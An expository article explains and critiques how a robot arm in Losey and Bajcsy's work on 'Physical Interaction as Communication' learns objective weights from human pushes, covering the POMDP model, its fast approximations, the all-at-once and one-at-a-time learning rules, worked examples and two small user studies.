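# "Physical Interaction as Communication": how a robot learns its objective from human corrections

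## Treating a push as evidence about what the person wants

"Physical Interaction as Communication" (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) is a robotics article about how a robot arm should respond when a person pushes it in the middle of a task. In its running example, an arm carries a coffee mug from a cabinet to a table, holding it so high that the mug would break if it slipped. A person sitting beside the arm pushes it down. Most robots would yield to the push and then, once the person let go, lift the mug back to its old height. The article argues that this response discards information. People often push a robot on purpose because it is doing something wrong, and such a push is evidence about what they want. The robot should use that evidence to change how it does the rest of the task.

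Physical human-robot interaction (pHRI) is direct contact in which a person pushes, pulls, twists or guides a robot. A correction is a push meant to change how the robot is doing its task.

### Why the arm goes back to its old path

Earlier work on contact was mostly about safety and control. In *Sources of human feedback*, a lecture for a robotics course, Bajcsy describes three standard responses to a push. A controller can reject the force as an error and keep driving the arm along its planned path. It can switch to gravity compensation, in which the motors support only the arm's own weight, so the person can move it anywhere. Or it can use impedance control, proposed by Neville Hogan in 1985, which Losey and colleagues describe as the most common approach.

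Impedance control makes the arm behave as if a spring and a damper tied it to its planned path. In the standard form the motion obeys

Mᵣ(q̈ − q̈ᵣ) + Bᵣ(q̇ − q̇ᵣ) + Kᵣ(q − qᵣ) = uₕ

Here q is the vector of actual joint positions and qᵣ is the vector of planned ones at that moment, the dots mark velocities and accelerations, and uₕ is the torque the person's push produces at the joints. The designer chooses the inertia Mᵣ, the damping Bᵣ and the stiffness Kᵣ. If someone pushes steadily on a single joint, the first two terms vanish and the joint settles at a distance uₕ/Kᵣ from the plan, so the same push moves a less stiff arm farther. When the person lets go, uₕ becomes zero and the arm can settle only at q = qᵣ. The push does not change qᵣ, so the person with the mug has to keep pushing until the task is over.

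Some more elaborate existing controllers stop the arm or re-time its planned motion when they detect contact. A 2016 shared-control design uses game theory to adjust the balance between following the path and sparing the person effort, so the arm becomes less stiff as the person pushes harder. That robot learns only how stiff to be, so it still carries the mug at the old height after the push.

Losey and colleagues trace all this to the assumption that the robot's objective is correct. The objective is a score for how well a given motion does the task, and the robot plans its path by maximising it. A controller that restores the path after every push therefore keeps the same objective, whatever the person does. Robohub's *Learning robot objectives from physical human interaction* (2018) explains that this would be the right policy if the original objective were correct, because the push would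 then be a disturbance, and the arm should give way for safety and then return. But the person felt a need to step in, which suggests that the objective was wrong. This inference depends on the push being deliberate. Someone who knocks the arm while reaching for a phone has given it no reason to lower the mug, and Losey and colleagues say only that interventions are "often" intentional.

A robot that treats a push as evidence about what the person wants can update its objective, or it can only bend its path in the direction of the push, as an earlier method by Losey and O'Malley does. The advantage of learning the objective is that the correction carries over to parts of the task the person has not touched. If a person pushes the arm closer to one table, a robot that has learned a preference for staying near tables will also move closer to a second table further along.

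### Learning what people want, before this work

Inferring a person's objective from their behaviour was already an established problem, called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Reinforcement learning starts from a reward and searches for behaviour that earns it. In IRL, a person demonstrates the task, sometimes by physically leading a passive robot arm through the motion, and the robot looks for a reward that would explain the demonstration. Later versions can use demonstrations that are only roughly optimal.

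The inference normally happens offline, after the demonstration has ended. This is also true of the IRL methods closest to the mug example, in which the person corrects the robot's proposed trajectory instead of supplying a whole new one. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021) describes one such method, in which the person adjusts keyframes (selected points along the path) and the robot passes through them the next time it meets the same task. This is sensible for a robot that will repeat one job many times, but it doesn't change how the robot moves the mug it is holding now.

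In shared autonomy, the robot learns during the task. Typically, a person steers an arm by remote control, and the robot infers from the first few inputs which object the person is reaching for, then helps. It infers only a goal position. The arm moves through free space, and the rest of the objective is fixed in advance. A preference such as "keep the mug low on the way" is harder to infer from an input because it concerns how the arm moves and has no single end point. In a 2019 method by Yin and colleagues, which falls somewhere between these cases, the robot learns a few candidate rewards beforehand and switches among them when a person pushes it. Losey and colleagues regard this as a simplified case of their own problem that applies when the designer knows enough to reduce a continuous range of objectives to a short list.

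"Physical Interaction as Communication" aims to learn the general kind of objective that inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) learns, but with the speed of shared autonomy. In a 2017 article carried by the World Economic Forum, Losey wrote that in impedance mode the robot consistently returned to its original trajectory, while in learning mode the feedback also changed how it continued to the goal.

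### Two conference papers and a journal article

The idea first appeared at the inaugural Conference on Robot Learning in November 2017. *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues, 2017) presented the formal model, derived a first learning rule from it and reported a test of the rule on ten people. Andrea Bajcsy, then at the University of California, Berkeley, and Dylan Losey, then at Rice University, contributed equally; their coauthors were Marcia O'Malley of Rice and Anca Dragan of Berkeley. The same four followed it in February 2018 with *Learning from Physical Human Corrections, One Feature at a Time* (Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues, 2018), at the Human-Robot Interaction conference. This paper proposed a second learning rule to account for the imprecision of real pushes.

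Losey and colleagues posted the longer article on 6 July 2021, and the *International Journal of Robotics Research* published it that October (volume 41, issue 1, dated 2022, pages 20–44). It presents both learning rules in a single derivation and adds simulations. One simulation compares the fast method with a fuller solution computed offline. The introduction calls this benchmark the gold standard, but it is a QMDP approximation, which assumes that the robot will learn the true objective at the next step. The comparison does not include the model's exact solution. The article's first user study has the same ten participants and statistics as the 2017 paper, so it is not a new replication.

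### The model, term by term

Let x be the robot's state, meaning the positions and velocities of its joints. The robot applies a torque uᵣ at the joints and the person, by pushing, applies uₕ. The state then changes according to

ẋ = f(x, uᵣ + uₕ)

where f stands for the arm's dynamics, which the model takes to be deterministic. The two torques enter as a sum, so the person has the same kind of physical influence on the arm as its own motors.

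The reward at each moment is

r(x, uᵣ, uₕ; θ) = θ · φ(x, uᵣ, uₕ) − λ‖uₕ‖²

The vector φ lists the task's features, which are the measurable aspects that might matter, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. For the mug, these could be closeness to the table and uprightness. The vector θ holds one weight per feature. It is the objective in the technical sense, because a robot that knew θ could compute the best way to do the task. Someone who puts a large weight on closeness to the table and a small one on uprightness will accept a slight tilt if the mug travels low, while someone with a very full mug will weight uprightness more heavily than closeness. The designer or user supplies the list of features, so the robot only has to find the weights.

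The second term penalizes human effort. It is the square of the push's force multiplied by a positive constant λ, so one hard shove gets a larger penalty than several light touches that add up to the same force. Losey and colleagues point out that effort could have been another feature in φ, but they wrote it separately to stress that the robot should not rely on human guidance.

If the robot knew θ, it would face an ordinary Markov decision process, a standard model of acting step by step in which the current state is fully visible, and the person would never need to intervene. But only the person knows θ. It differs between people and between tasks, and one person's θ may change from day to day. The authors therefore treat θ as a part of the state that the robot cannot see. The problem becomes a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, with these components:

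- The full state is the pair (x, θ). The robot can sense x, and θ stays constant through the task.
- The robot's actions are its torques uᵣ, and its observations are the person's torques uₕ.
- The dynamics above govern how the state changes, and the reward is the one just given, with a discount factor γ on future reward.
- An observation model gives the probability of each possible push for each possible θ.

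The robot already knows x, so it is uncertain only about θ. It holds a belief b(θ), a probability distribution over possible objectives, and uses each push as evidence to revise that belief.

### What makes a push informative

The observation model carries the thesis of the article. It is

P(uₕ | x, uᵣ; θ) = exp[Q(x, uᵣ + uₕ; θ)] / ∫ exp[Q(x, uᵣ + ũ; θ)] dũ

Q is the long-run value, under θ, of applying the combined torque now and acting optimally from then on. The integral over every push ũ the person could have made makes the probabilities add up to one. For a given θ, a push whose value is one unit higher is e (about 2.7) times as likely. So the person tends to push in ways that help achieve what they want, but does so imperfectly. This form comes from maximum-entropy IRL and from models of human behaviour in cognitive science.

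Bayes' rule turns this into learning. After a push, the new belief in each θ is proportional to the old belief multiplied by the probability of that push under that θ:

b′(θ) ∝ P(uₕ | x, uᵣ; θ) · b(θ)

As a made-up example, suppose the robot assigns a 20% chance to "this person wants the mug low" and 80% to "this person does not care about height", and that the person can only push down, do nothing or push up. Let these options have values of 2, 0 and −2 for someone who wants the mug low. The formula then gives a probability of about 87% that this person pushes down. All three options have equal value for someone who does not care about height, so the probability of a downward push is one third. One downward push therefore raises the robot's belief that the person wants the mug low from 20% to about 39%, and a second under the same conditions raises it to about 63%.

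If the observation model is instead uniform, every push is equally probable whatever the person wants. The probability of the push is then the same for every θ, so it cancels in Bayes' rule and the belief stays at 20% however often the person pushes. A robot that uses this model and tracks its path compliantly is just a robot under impedance control. The older approach, which treats a push as a disturbance, is therefore a special case of the same framework, in which pushes are assumed to carry no information about what the person wants. That assumption is rather implausible when the person keeps pushing the same way.

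When it values a push, the formula also assumes that the robot will behave optimally from the next step onward, as though it had learned θ by then. The modelled person therefore pushes as if this correction will be enough. Someone who has watched the arm ignore three corrections might well push harder or for longer, but the formula has no term for that history.

### An observation that also moves the arm

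In a textbook POMDP, an observation, such as a sensor reading, only informs the robot. Bajcsy and colleagues noted in 2017 that pushes are unusual in two ways. They affect the reward, through the effort term, and they change the robot's state. When a person pushes the arm down, the push lowers the mug as well as showing that the person wants it lower.

A planner that solved the POMDP exactly would predict the person's future pushes and choose its own torques to account for them. It could then leave some of the lowering to the person, who would probably do it anyway. The effort penalty discourages this, but how strongly depends on λ. "Physical Interaction as Communication" instead argues that the robot "should consider uH only for its information value", and the paper's later approximations have that effect.

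"Physical Interaction as Communication" uses the POMDP to define the best response to a push, so that faster methods can approximate that response and be compared on the same terms. It does not propose running a POMDP solver on the arm, because an exact solution would take far too long to compute while someone is holding it.

### The person as a second player

The POMDP has one decision-maker, the robot, and represents the person only as a formula that produces pushes. In a footnote, Losey and colleagues remark that the most general formulation of pHRI would be a cooperative inverse reinforcement learning game, which Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues defined in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). In this game, a human and a robot receive identical payoffs from a reward that only the human can see, though both know the prior distribution over possible rewards. The shared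 payoffs give the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, even though the game specifies neither aim. Solving the game yields the best policy for both players, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that this also reduces to solving a POMDP.

The difference would show in how the person pushes. Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018), in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, note that the human in such a game may accept a worse result now if it gives the robot more information. For example, the person might push the mug much lower than they want it, to make their preference clear. But to teach optimally, the person has to think about how the robot learns as well as about the task, and Osa and colleagues suspect that in complicated robot experiments people may find it easier just to do the task well.

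The observation model in the journal article assumes that people push to improve the motion and that any teaching is a by-product. There is some theoretical support for erring in that direction. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) distinguishes a literal human, who simply acts well, from a pedagogic human, who acts so as to be understood. A literal robot expects the first kind of human, and a pedagogic robot expects the second. The paper proves that in any game with a common payoff, a literal robot paired with a pedagogic human does better than a pedagogic robot paired with a literal human. A robot that takes a deliberate teacher's pushes at face value is therefore making the less harmful of the two mistakes.

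## Turning a push into a new objective during the task

The POMDP is too large to solve exactly during a task. For an arm with seven joints and two features, the hidden and visible state together have 16 dimensions: seven positions, seven velocities and two weights. Losey and colleagues point out that recent solvers could not exactly solve even a toy problem with a four-dimensional state within a second. The researchers needed an answer within milliseconds or seconds, so they simplified the problem in stages, each of which has a drawback for the robot.

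### What the robot gives up for speed

They start with the QMDP approximation. If the robot will know θ at the next step anyway, acting and learning become separate problems. To act, the robot averages the long-run value of each torque over its current belief,

Q(x, uᵣ, b) = ∫ b(θ) Q(x, uᵣ; θ) dθ

and applies the torque with the highest average. To learn, it applies Bayes' rule to each push. The cost is that the robot never probes for information. An arm that could not tell whether a person minded the mug's height or its tilt might lower the mug, leave it tilted, and see whether the person still pushed. A QMDP robot has no reason to try this, because the approximation promises it the answer a moment later anyway.

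The robot also replaces its belief with a single estimate, θ̂, the most probable value of θ given the pushes so far (the maximum a posteriori, or MAP, estimate). This discards the uncertainty in the belief. Two robots that reach the same θ̂, one after twenty consistent pushes and the other after a single clumsy push, will move the same way and learn equally fast from the next push.

Finally, the robot plans trajectories instead of policies. A policy specifies an action for every state the arm might reach, while a trajectory ξ is one path from start to goal. If the features depend only on the state, the task reward of a path is θ · Φ(ξ), where the feature count Φ(ξ) is the sum of φ over every point on the path. An existing trajectory optimiser can search for the path ξᵣ that maximises θ̂ · Φ(ξ), which is much easier than finding an action for every state. But Losey and colleagues acknowledge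 that preferences about timing would need a different way of inferring what the person intended, and perhaps a return to policies.

### The loop

At every time step the robot does the following:

1. It tracks the planned path compliantly, with the torque uᵣ = Bᵣ(q̇ᵣ − q̇) + Kᵣ(qᵣ − q), a simplified form of impedance control.
2. If the person is pushing, it bends the planned path in the direction of the push. The result is the intended trajectory, ξₕ = ξᵣ + μA⁻¹Uₕ.
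3. It compares the feature counts of the two paths and updates θ̂.
4. It plans a new path with the updated weights.

The robot replans the whole path from start to goal, although planning only from the arm's current position would be faster. If every plan began there, the arm would never resist a push, and the person could not feel where the robot planned to go or judge whether it needed another correction.

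Replanning is the slow step. In *Learning the Correct Robot Trajectory in Real-Time from Physical Human Interactions*, Losey and O'Malley (2019) wrote that it limits this approach to a few features and simple tasks in practice, because an optimiser needs more than a second in more complex settings. In their simulation of a two-joint arm making a stirring motion, a replanning robot took 86.3 milliseconds per update. Their alternative, which adjusts the parameters of the path directly, took 0.022 milliseconds and reached a similar error. Twelve updates a second is still quick compared with a person's push on the arm, so the delay matters mostly for harder planning problems.

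### From a push to an intended trajectory

The bending formula uses a push at one instant to change the whole path. Uₕ has an entry for every time step, equal to the push at the current step and zero everywhere else. The constant μ sets how far the path bends, and the matrix A sets the shape of the bend. If A were the identity matrix, only the point under the person's hand would move, and the path would have a spike in it. Losey and colleagues use a matrix that penalises changes in velocity. This matrix ties each point to its neighbours, so the bend spreads out and fades towards the two fixed ends.

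The idea comes from Losey and O'Malley's *Trajectory Deformations from Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2017). They chose the bend that best balances following the person's force against keeping the change smooth. They measured smoothness by jerk, the rate of change of acceleration, because human reaching movements come close to minimising it. They assumed that the person would keep applying the same force over the whole deformed stretch, and they fixed position and velocity at both ends so that the person would feel no jolt. Their robot simply followed the bent path and rejoined the old one after a set interval.

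The later work treats the bent path as evidence about θ, so choosing A means assuming something about what people mean when they push. Bajcsy and colleagues wrote in 2017 that their experiments used a norm based on acceleration, but the journal article describes one based on velocity. Both papers report the same first user study, so it is unclear which norm the arm used.

### Deriving the all-at-once rule

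The robot needs to know how probable an intended trajectory is under each θ. Losey and colleagues carry their model of the person over from single pushes to whole paths:

P(ξₕ | ξᵣ; θ) = exp[θ · Φ(ξₕ) − λ‖ξₕ − ξᵣ‖²] / ∫ exp[θ · Φ(ξ) − λ‖ξ − ξᵣ‖²] dξ

According to this formula, people tend to intend paths that score well under their own objective and stay close to the robot's plan. The distance penalty stands in for effort. The denominator, or normaliser, covers every path the person could have intended, which is too many to add up. Laplace's method gets around this by replacing the exponent with a quadratic approximation around ξᵣ, which turns the integral into a Gaussian one with a known answer. The article gives the result as

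P(ξₕ | ξᵣ; θ) ≈ exp[θ · Φ(ξₕ) − θ · Φ(ξᵣ) − λ‖ξₕ − ξᵣ‖²]

The robot also starts with a Gaussian prior, centred on its initial weights θ̂⁰ with variance α. If the pushes are independent of one another once θ is known, their log-probabilities add. The effort penalty does not involve θ, so it drops out, and the best estimate is the θ that maximises

Σ θ · (Φ(ξₕ) − Φ(ξᵣ)) − ‖θ − θ̂⁰‖² / 2α

where the sum runs over all the pushes so far. Setting the gradient to zero gives θ̂ = θ̂⁰ + α Σ (Φ(ξₕ) − Φ(ξᵣ)). Each new push adds one term to the sum, so the robot can update its previous estimate without storing the earlier pushes:

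θ_new = θ_old + α(Φ(ξₕ) − Φ(ξᵣ))

In all-at-once learning, the robot raises the weight on a feature if the intended trajectory has more of that feature than the planned one, and lowers the weight if it has less.

Although the derivation doesn't make this clear, the approximation omits two terms that a full Laplace approximation includes, one for the slope of the reward at the point of expansion and one for its curvature. Both generally depend on θ. *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples* (2012), which applies Laplace's method to a similar likelihood, keeps both. The slope term would vanish if ξᵣ were the best path under the θ being considered, but the robot planned ξᵣ for its current estimate of θ, and the update must consider other values.

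Without those terms, the evidence is linear in θ, so only the prior keeps the best estimate finite. The prior's variance α is also the learning rate.

### A worked example

Suppose a path has three points between its fixed ends, all at height 0.4, and μ is 0.2. The matrix A has 2 on its diagonal and −1 beside it, which penalises differences between neighbouring points. A person pushes down on the middle point with a force of 1, so Uₕ = (0, −1, 0).

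The middle column of A⁻¹ is (0.5, 1, 0.5), so the three points move by −0.1, −0.2 and −0.1, to heights of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.3. If the feature is closeness to the table, defined as 1 minus height, its count rises from 1.8 to 2.2. With α = 0.5, the weight on closeness goes from 0 to 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. The robot then replans with this positive weight, which favors carrying the mug lower even at points the person never touched.

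If A had been the identity matrix, the same push would have lowered only the middle point, and the weight would have risen to 0.1. How much the robot learns from a push therefore depends on A, which the designer chooses in advance.

The example also shows what the missing terms do. Closeness is linear in height, so if the heights have no limits, the normaliser has an exact form, which subtracts 3θ²/4λ from the expression that the robot maximises. With λ = 1, the best weight after one push is about 0.11 instead of 0.2. The gap widens with identical pushes, because the simple rule adds 0.2 every time while the exact weight levels off near 0.27. In practice, people stop pushing once the mug is low enough, which also stops the learning. But this makes θ̂ look more like a setting that the person adjusts until the arm moves acceptably than a calibrated estimate of what they want.

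### The same update from other starting points

Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012) had already arrived at this update in a different setting. *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning* studies systems, such as search engines, that propose something and receive a slightly better version from the user. A user who clicks on the second and fourth results in effect suggests a better ranking, though probably not the best one. The paper's algorithm, the Preference Perceptron, adds the features of the improved version to its weights and subtracts those of its own proposal. This is the same as the all-at-once rule when the proposals are paths and the learning rate is 1.

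The connection is useful because coactive learning has a proven bound on regret, the value the user loses when the system does not offer the best option. If every correction recovers at least a fixed fraction of that loss, average regret after T rounds shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. Shivaswamy and Joachims proved that no algorithm can improve on this rate in general. *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback* (2016) extends the proof to robot trajectories. *Learning Online from Corrective Feedback* (2021) derives the same update as a gradient step on a convex loss, with the same worst-case rate.

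The guarantee is less reassuring for someone holding a robot arm, because it describes an average over many rounds and a single task may last only 15 seconds. It also requires the corrected path to be better than the planned one, and corrections that fall short add a penalty to the bound. Here, the robot constructs the corrected path from the force of the person's push, and the person never sees or approves that path.

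Losey and colleagues add that the update is analogous to online maximum margin planning, an IRL method, if the robot treats ξₕ as a new demonstration and leaves out that method's loss function. They say their new contribution is to derive the update from a hidden objective and use it during the task.

Trajectory deformation is also a special case, in which the robot adopts ξₕ as its new plan but doesn't update the weights. If it changes neither the plan nor the weights, the result is impedance control.

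### Simulations against QMDP and deformation

Losey and colleagues compared these options in simulation, with a point robot carrying a cup across a plane. In one task, the robot began with a straight path and the simulated person wanted the cup nearer the table. Whenever the robot strayed too far from the desired path, the person guided it back. The QMDP robot kept a full belief, but over only two possible weights, 0 and 1, and it began with a 10% belief in the correct weight, 1.

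The QMDP robot learned faster and needed one fewer correction than the robot with the fast rule. Both had much less regret than impedance control. The simulated person in this test did not follow the observation model, so the authors repeated the test with one who did. In the repeat, normalised regret was 0.55 for QMDP and 0.62 for the fast rule.

"Physical Interaction as Communication" calls this difference negligible compared with the gap with impedance control, but it is still about 13% more regret in a problem with only one unknown weight. The test also can't show how much a robot loses by never probing, because neither robot probes. A full QMDP solution requires too much computation with more dimensions, so nobody can easily check whether the difference stays small on a real arm.

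In another task, the simulated person wanted the robot to stop carrying coffee over a laptop. The learning robot avoided the laptop on its own after four corrections. The deforming robot only accumulated local bends, and the article shows its path still changing through seven corrections. The preprint states in one sentence that the person "expends more effort with Learning", but this is almost certainly a slip, because the figure caption and conclusion from the same simulation both report less effort. Losey and O'Malley saw a similar pattern in their 2019 stirring simulation, where the person had to keep intervening with a robot that only deformed its path.

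### Ten people and a robot arm

The first user study compared a learning controller with an impedance controller on a JACO2, a seven-joint arm made by Kinova. Ten people aged 18 to 34 from the Berkeley community took part. All had technical backgrounds, and none had used this robot before. After a practice task, they corrected the arm in three others: keeping a cup upright, carrying it closer to the table, and keeping it away from a laptop. Everyone did each task twice with each controller, and the experimenters varied which controller came first.

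The experimenters also set the objective. They showed participants the robot's original path and the desired one, then asked them to get the robot to follow the desired path with as little contact as possible. This gave them a known target to measure against. It also means the study tested whether people can convey a path they had just seen, which is easier than conveying a preference they have never put into words.

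Learning reduced the total force people applied (F(1,116) = 86.29), the time they spent in contact (F = 75.52) and the task cost, which is how far the relevant feature ended up from its ideal value (F = 21.85; p < 0.0001 for all three). F compares the variation that the controller explains with the remaining variation. A second attempt helped slightly under impedance control but not under learning, though the overall effect of practice was not significant.

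Participants also filled in a survey on a seven-point scale, scored so that higher is always better:

| Survey measure | Impedance | Learning | F(1,9) | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robot understood what I wanted | 1.70 | 5.10 | 118.56 | < 0.0001 |
| It took little effort to correct | 1.25 | 5.10 | 85.25 | < 0.0001 |
| It collaborated with me | 1.80 | 4.80 | 55.86 | < 0.0001 |
| Its response was easy to anticipate | 4.90 | 4.70 | 0.06 | 0.82 |
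| Its response was not surprising | 3.10 | 3.70 | 0.89 | 0.37 |

The learning robot was no more predictable than the one that did not learn. One participant said that after a hard enough push it would sometimes "seem to fall into another mode" and then do the task correctly. One might expect this, because a person who feels the arm's stiffness still cannot see the weights change or know what path the optimiser will choose next.

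The statistics for force, time and cost deserve some caution because the analysis may have treated repeated trials by the same person as independent. Ten people doing three tasks twice with two controllers makes 120 trials. An overall mean and terms for controller, attempt and their interaction use four degrees of freedom, which leaves exactly 116 and no room for a participant term. Yet "Physical Interaction as Communication" describes the test as repeated-measures, and for the second study it does name the participant as a random effect. If all 120 trials were treated as independent, the p-values overstate how well results from ten people generalize. The direction of the result is probably still right, since the effects are large and the survey tests, which have nine residual degrees of freedom, do account for the number of participants. But results from ten technically trained people are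 weak evidence of how an older person at home would push a robot.

The study also compared learning with an impedance-controlled arm, which returns to the wrong path by design and so was bound to need more pushing. It had no deformation condition, in which a push changes the path but not the objective, so the article's only evidence that learning an objective works better than deformation comes from simulation. The robot's learning problem was also about as easy as it could be. The robot already had the right feature for each task and had to learn only one weight, so a clumsy push could teach it too much or too little about the cup's height but nothing about the cup's tilt.

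## Deciding which feature a push was meant to change

When the robot has two weights to learn, a clumsy push can change the wrong one. Someone who presses a seven-joint arm down towards the table will rarely keep the mug perfectly level. The all-at-once rule treats the tilt as intentional and adjusts the weight for tilt too. Changing a weight that the person did not mean to change is called unintended learning. The person then has to push again to level the mug, and that push may well change its height.

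Bajcsy and colleagues wrote in their 2018 blog post that a push may carry information about only some of the weights, and that people have difficulty guiding a complex, possibly unfamiliar robot by hand. The robot can add to the error when it interprets the push. Its path is a sequence of joint positions, and the bending formula moves each joint in proportion to the torque the push produces there. Even a push straight down on the mug produces torque at several joints, and turning them all in proportion will generally rotate the hand as well as lower it. The intended trajectory the robot computes can therefore include a tilt that the person's push did not.

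A robot can also learn the wrong thing from a correction because it has no feature for what the person is correcting. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) studies that problem. In this section, the robot has the right features and has to work out which of them the person meant to change.

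### Deriving the one-at-a-time rule

Losey and colleagues changed the learning rule so that the robot could cope with people who teach imperfectly. Some work on algorithmic teaching tries to improve the teacher instead, by having the robot advise people on how to give better demonstrations.

"Physical Interaction as Communication" assumes that the person means to change only one feature at each time step. Let ΔΦ = Φ(ξₕ) − Φ(ξᵣ) be the observed change in the feature counts. Several entries of ΔΦ are usually non-zero, so the robot has to work out which feature the person meant to change.

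The derivation starts with what a perfect correction of feature i would look like. If the robot changed the weight θ̂ᵢ slightly and replanned, the path ξᵣ would shift, and the feature counts would shift in the direction

Jᵢ = ∂Φ(ξᵣ)/∂θ̂ᵢ

A person who wanted to alter only that weight, and who pushed perfectly, would produce a ΔΦ that points along Jᵢ. Real pushes do this only roughly, so the article gives them the likelihood

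P(ΔΦ | i) ∝ exp|Jᵢ · ΔΦ|

The robot picks the feature i* with the largest |Jᵢ · ΔΦ| and learns only from the change in that feature. The dot product is large when the observed change ΔΦ lines up with Jᵢ. The robot takes the absolute value because the person may want either more or less of the feature.

Computing Jᵢ during the task is too slow, because the robot would have to find out how its optimal path responds to each weight. Losey and colleagues therefore assume that changing a weight mostly changes its own feature. They replace Jᵢ with (0, …, 1, …, 0), where the 1 is in position i. The dot product then reduces to ΔΦᵢ, so i* is simply the feature whose count changed most. The robot sets the other entries to zero and applies the earlier update to what remains:

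θ_new = θ_old + α(0, …, ΔΦᵢ*, …, 0)

The robot chooses again at every time step which feature to update. A person can lower the mug with one push and level it with the next, and the robot will learn about both height and tilt. During a long push, it may update the height weight at one time step and the tilt weight at the next. But it cannot update both in the same time step, even if the person is deliberately correcting both.

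Which feature changed most also depends on how the designer scales the features. According to a footnote in the article, all the features have the same sensitivity, but the designer still has to decide how much tilt is equivalent to a given change in height. Suppose a push lowers one point on the path by 10 centimetres and tilts the mug there by 15 degrees. If one unit is a metre of height or 180 degrees of tilt, the changes are 0.10 and about 0.08, and the robot learns about height. If one unit of tilt is 90 degrees instead, the tilt change is about 0.17, and the robot learns about tilt. Under all-at-once learning, the same rescaling would affect only how far the tilt weight moves.

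### The downward push with a tilt

The earlier worked example had α = 0.5 and a downward push that raised the count for closeness to the table by 0.4. Suppose the robot also has a tilt feature, and the same push raises the tilt count by 0.15. All-at-once learning changes the closeness weight by 0.2 and the tilt weight by 0.075, so the robot acquires a slight preference for a tilted mug. One-at-a-time learning changes only the closeness weight, by 0.2, which is what the person wanted.

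If the push happens to change tilt by 0.45, the one-at-a-time rule picks the wrong feature. The weight on tilt rises by 0.225 and the weight on closeness stays at zero, so the robot learns to tilt the mug but not to lower it. All-at-once learning would have changed the weight on closeness by 0.2 and the weight on tilt by 0.225, which is also a poor result but includes the intended correction. The one-at-a-time rule avoids many small errors, but when it picks the wrong feature, it omits the intended correction entirely.

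The likelihood gives little support for such a firm choice. If both features are equally probable beforehand and each Jᵢ has length 1, the person meant closeness with 56% probability in the first case and tilt with 51% probability in the second. These percentages depend on the length of Jᵢ, which the article doesn't specify, but the rule doesn't use them in any case. A more cautious robot could scale each feature's update by the probability that the person meant that feature.

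The simplified Jᵢ can also cause a wrong choice by itself. Suppose this arm tends to tilt the mug when carrying it lower. A small rise in the weight on closeness might then change closeness and tilt in the proportions (1, 0.3), while the same rise in the weight on tilt changes them in the proportions (0.3, 0.5). For the push that changes the counts by 0.4 and 0.45, the original formula gives closeness a score of 0.535 and tilt a score of 0.345. The robot would have correctly chosen closeness, because a person who wants this arm lower would be expected to cause some tilt too.

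### Simulated people with and without bias

Losey and colleagues first compared the two rules on the simulated point robot from their other tests. The features were path length, height above the table and distance from the person, with the weight on path length fixed. The simulated person's true weights were 0.5 for height above the table and 0 for distance from the person, and the robot started with both weights at 0.

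When the simulated person guided the robot exactly to the desired path, the two rules gave identical results. The robot learned the table weight and left the other weight unchanged.

The noisy person drew each push from a Gaussian distribution around the ideal one, with a bias towards pulling the robot to their own body. This person corrected the all-at-once robot in an average of 5.24 time steps and the one-at-a-time robot in 3.56, about a third fewer. The all-at-once robot learned early on that distance from the person mattered, and the person then spent extra effort trying to undo this.

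The bias probably explains much of the difference, because all-at-once learning adds up the feature changes from every push. Random errors would partly cancel, but a steady pull towards the body accumulates. The simulation also favours one-at-a-time learning, because the person had only one weight to correct.

### Twelve people and two rules

In their second user study, Losey and colleagues ran both rules on the same JACO2 arm as before. The participants were 12 members of the Berkeley community aged 18 to 30. Eleven had technical backgrounds, and none had used the robot. Bajcsy's doctoral dissertation, *Bridging Safety and Learning in Human-Robot Interaction* (2022), reports the same study with the same figures, so it is not a replication.

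The study had a two-by-two design, in which every participant used both rules on both tasks. In each task, the arm took a cup from the participant and put it down on the table. It carried the cup too high in both tasks, and in the two-feature task it also held the cup at the wrong angle. The robot could change its weights for table distance and cup angle in both tasks, so even in the one-feature task a push could spoil the cup angle weight, which was already right.

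Participants first practised keeping a cup level with a robot that had only that one weight to learn. As in the first study, they saw the original and desired paths before each task. The experimenters also told them which features the robot knew about, which rule it was using and how the rules differed, to reduce the effect of people working out the rule as they went along. They did not tell anyone how to push, but a person who knows that the robot will learn about one feature at a time has a reason to correct one feature at a time. The abstract of the 2018 conference paper, reproduced in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Anca Dragan Teaches Robots How to Behave* (2018), reports that "users teaching one-at-a-time perform better". That could be due to a change in how people taught as well as in how the robot learned, and someone at home who had not heard the explanation might benefit less.

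The results differed between the two tasks:

| Measure | One-feature task | Two-feature task |
|---|---|---|
| Final alignment with the true objective | No significant difference | One-at-a-time better |
| Final error in cup angle | One-at-a-time better | One-at-a-time better |
| Final error in table distance | One-at-a-time worse | One-at-a-time better |
| Updates in the wrong direction | Fewer with one-at-a-time | Fewer with one-at-a-time |
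| Interaction time and force | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Alignment is the dot product of the true weights and the robot's final weights. One-at-a-time learning scored higher overall (F(1,81) = 29.86, p < 0.0001), but the advantage varied by task (interaction F = 13.07, p < 0.01). In follow-up tests, the benefit was significant only where both weights started out wrong. The dot product also rises when the learned weights are larger, but the regret of the path the robot would plan with its final weights showed a similar pattern, so larger weights alone are unlikely to explain the result.

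Losey and colleagues were surprised that, for the table in the one-feature task, one-at-a-time learning left a larger error than all-at-once learning (p < 0.001). The example with a tilt change of 0.45 suggests one possible reason. Whenever a push towards the table changes the cup's angle more than its height, the one-at-a-time robot learns nothing about the table from that push. The all-at-once robot always updates the table weight, the only weight that needed to change in this task.

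One-at-a-time learning made fewer updates in the wrong direction than all-at-once learning, both for the cup weight (F(1,81) = 44.91) and for the table weight (F = 22.02; p < 0.0001 for both). This is weaker evidence than it looks, because one-at-a-time learning updates one weight per time step, while all-at-once learning can update both. It would tend to make fewer wrong updates even if it chose the feature at random. The share of updates that went the wrong way would have been a fairer measure.

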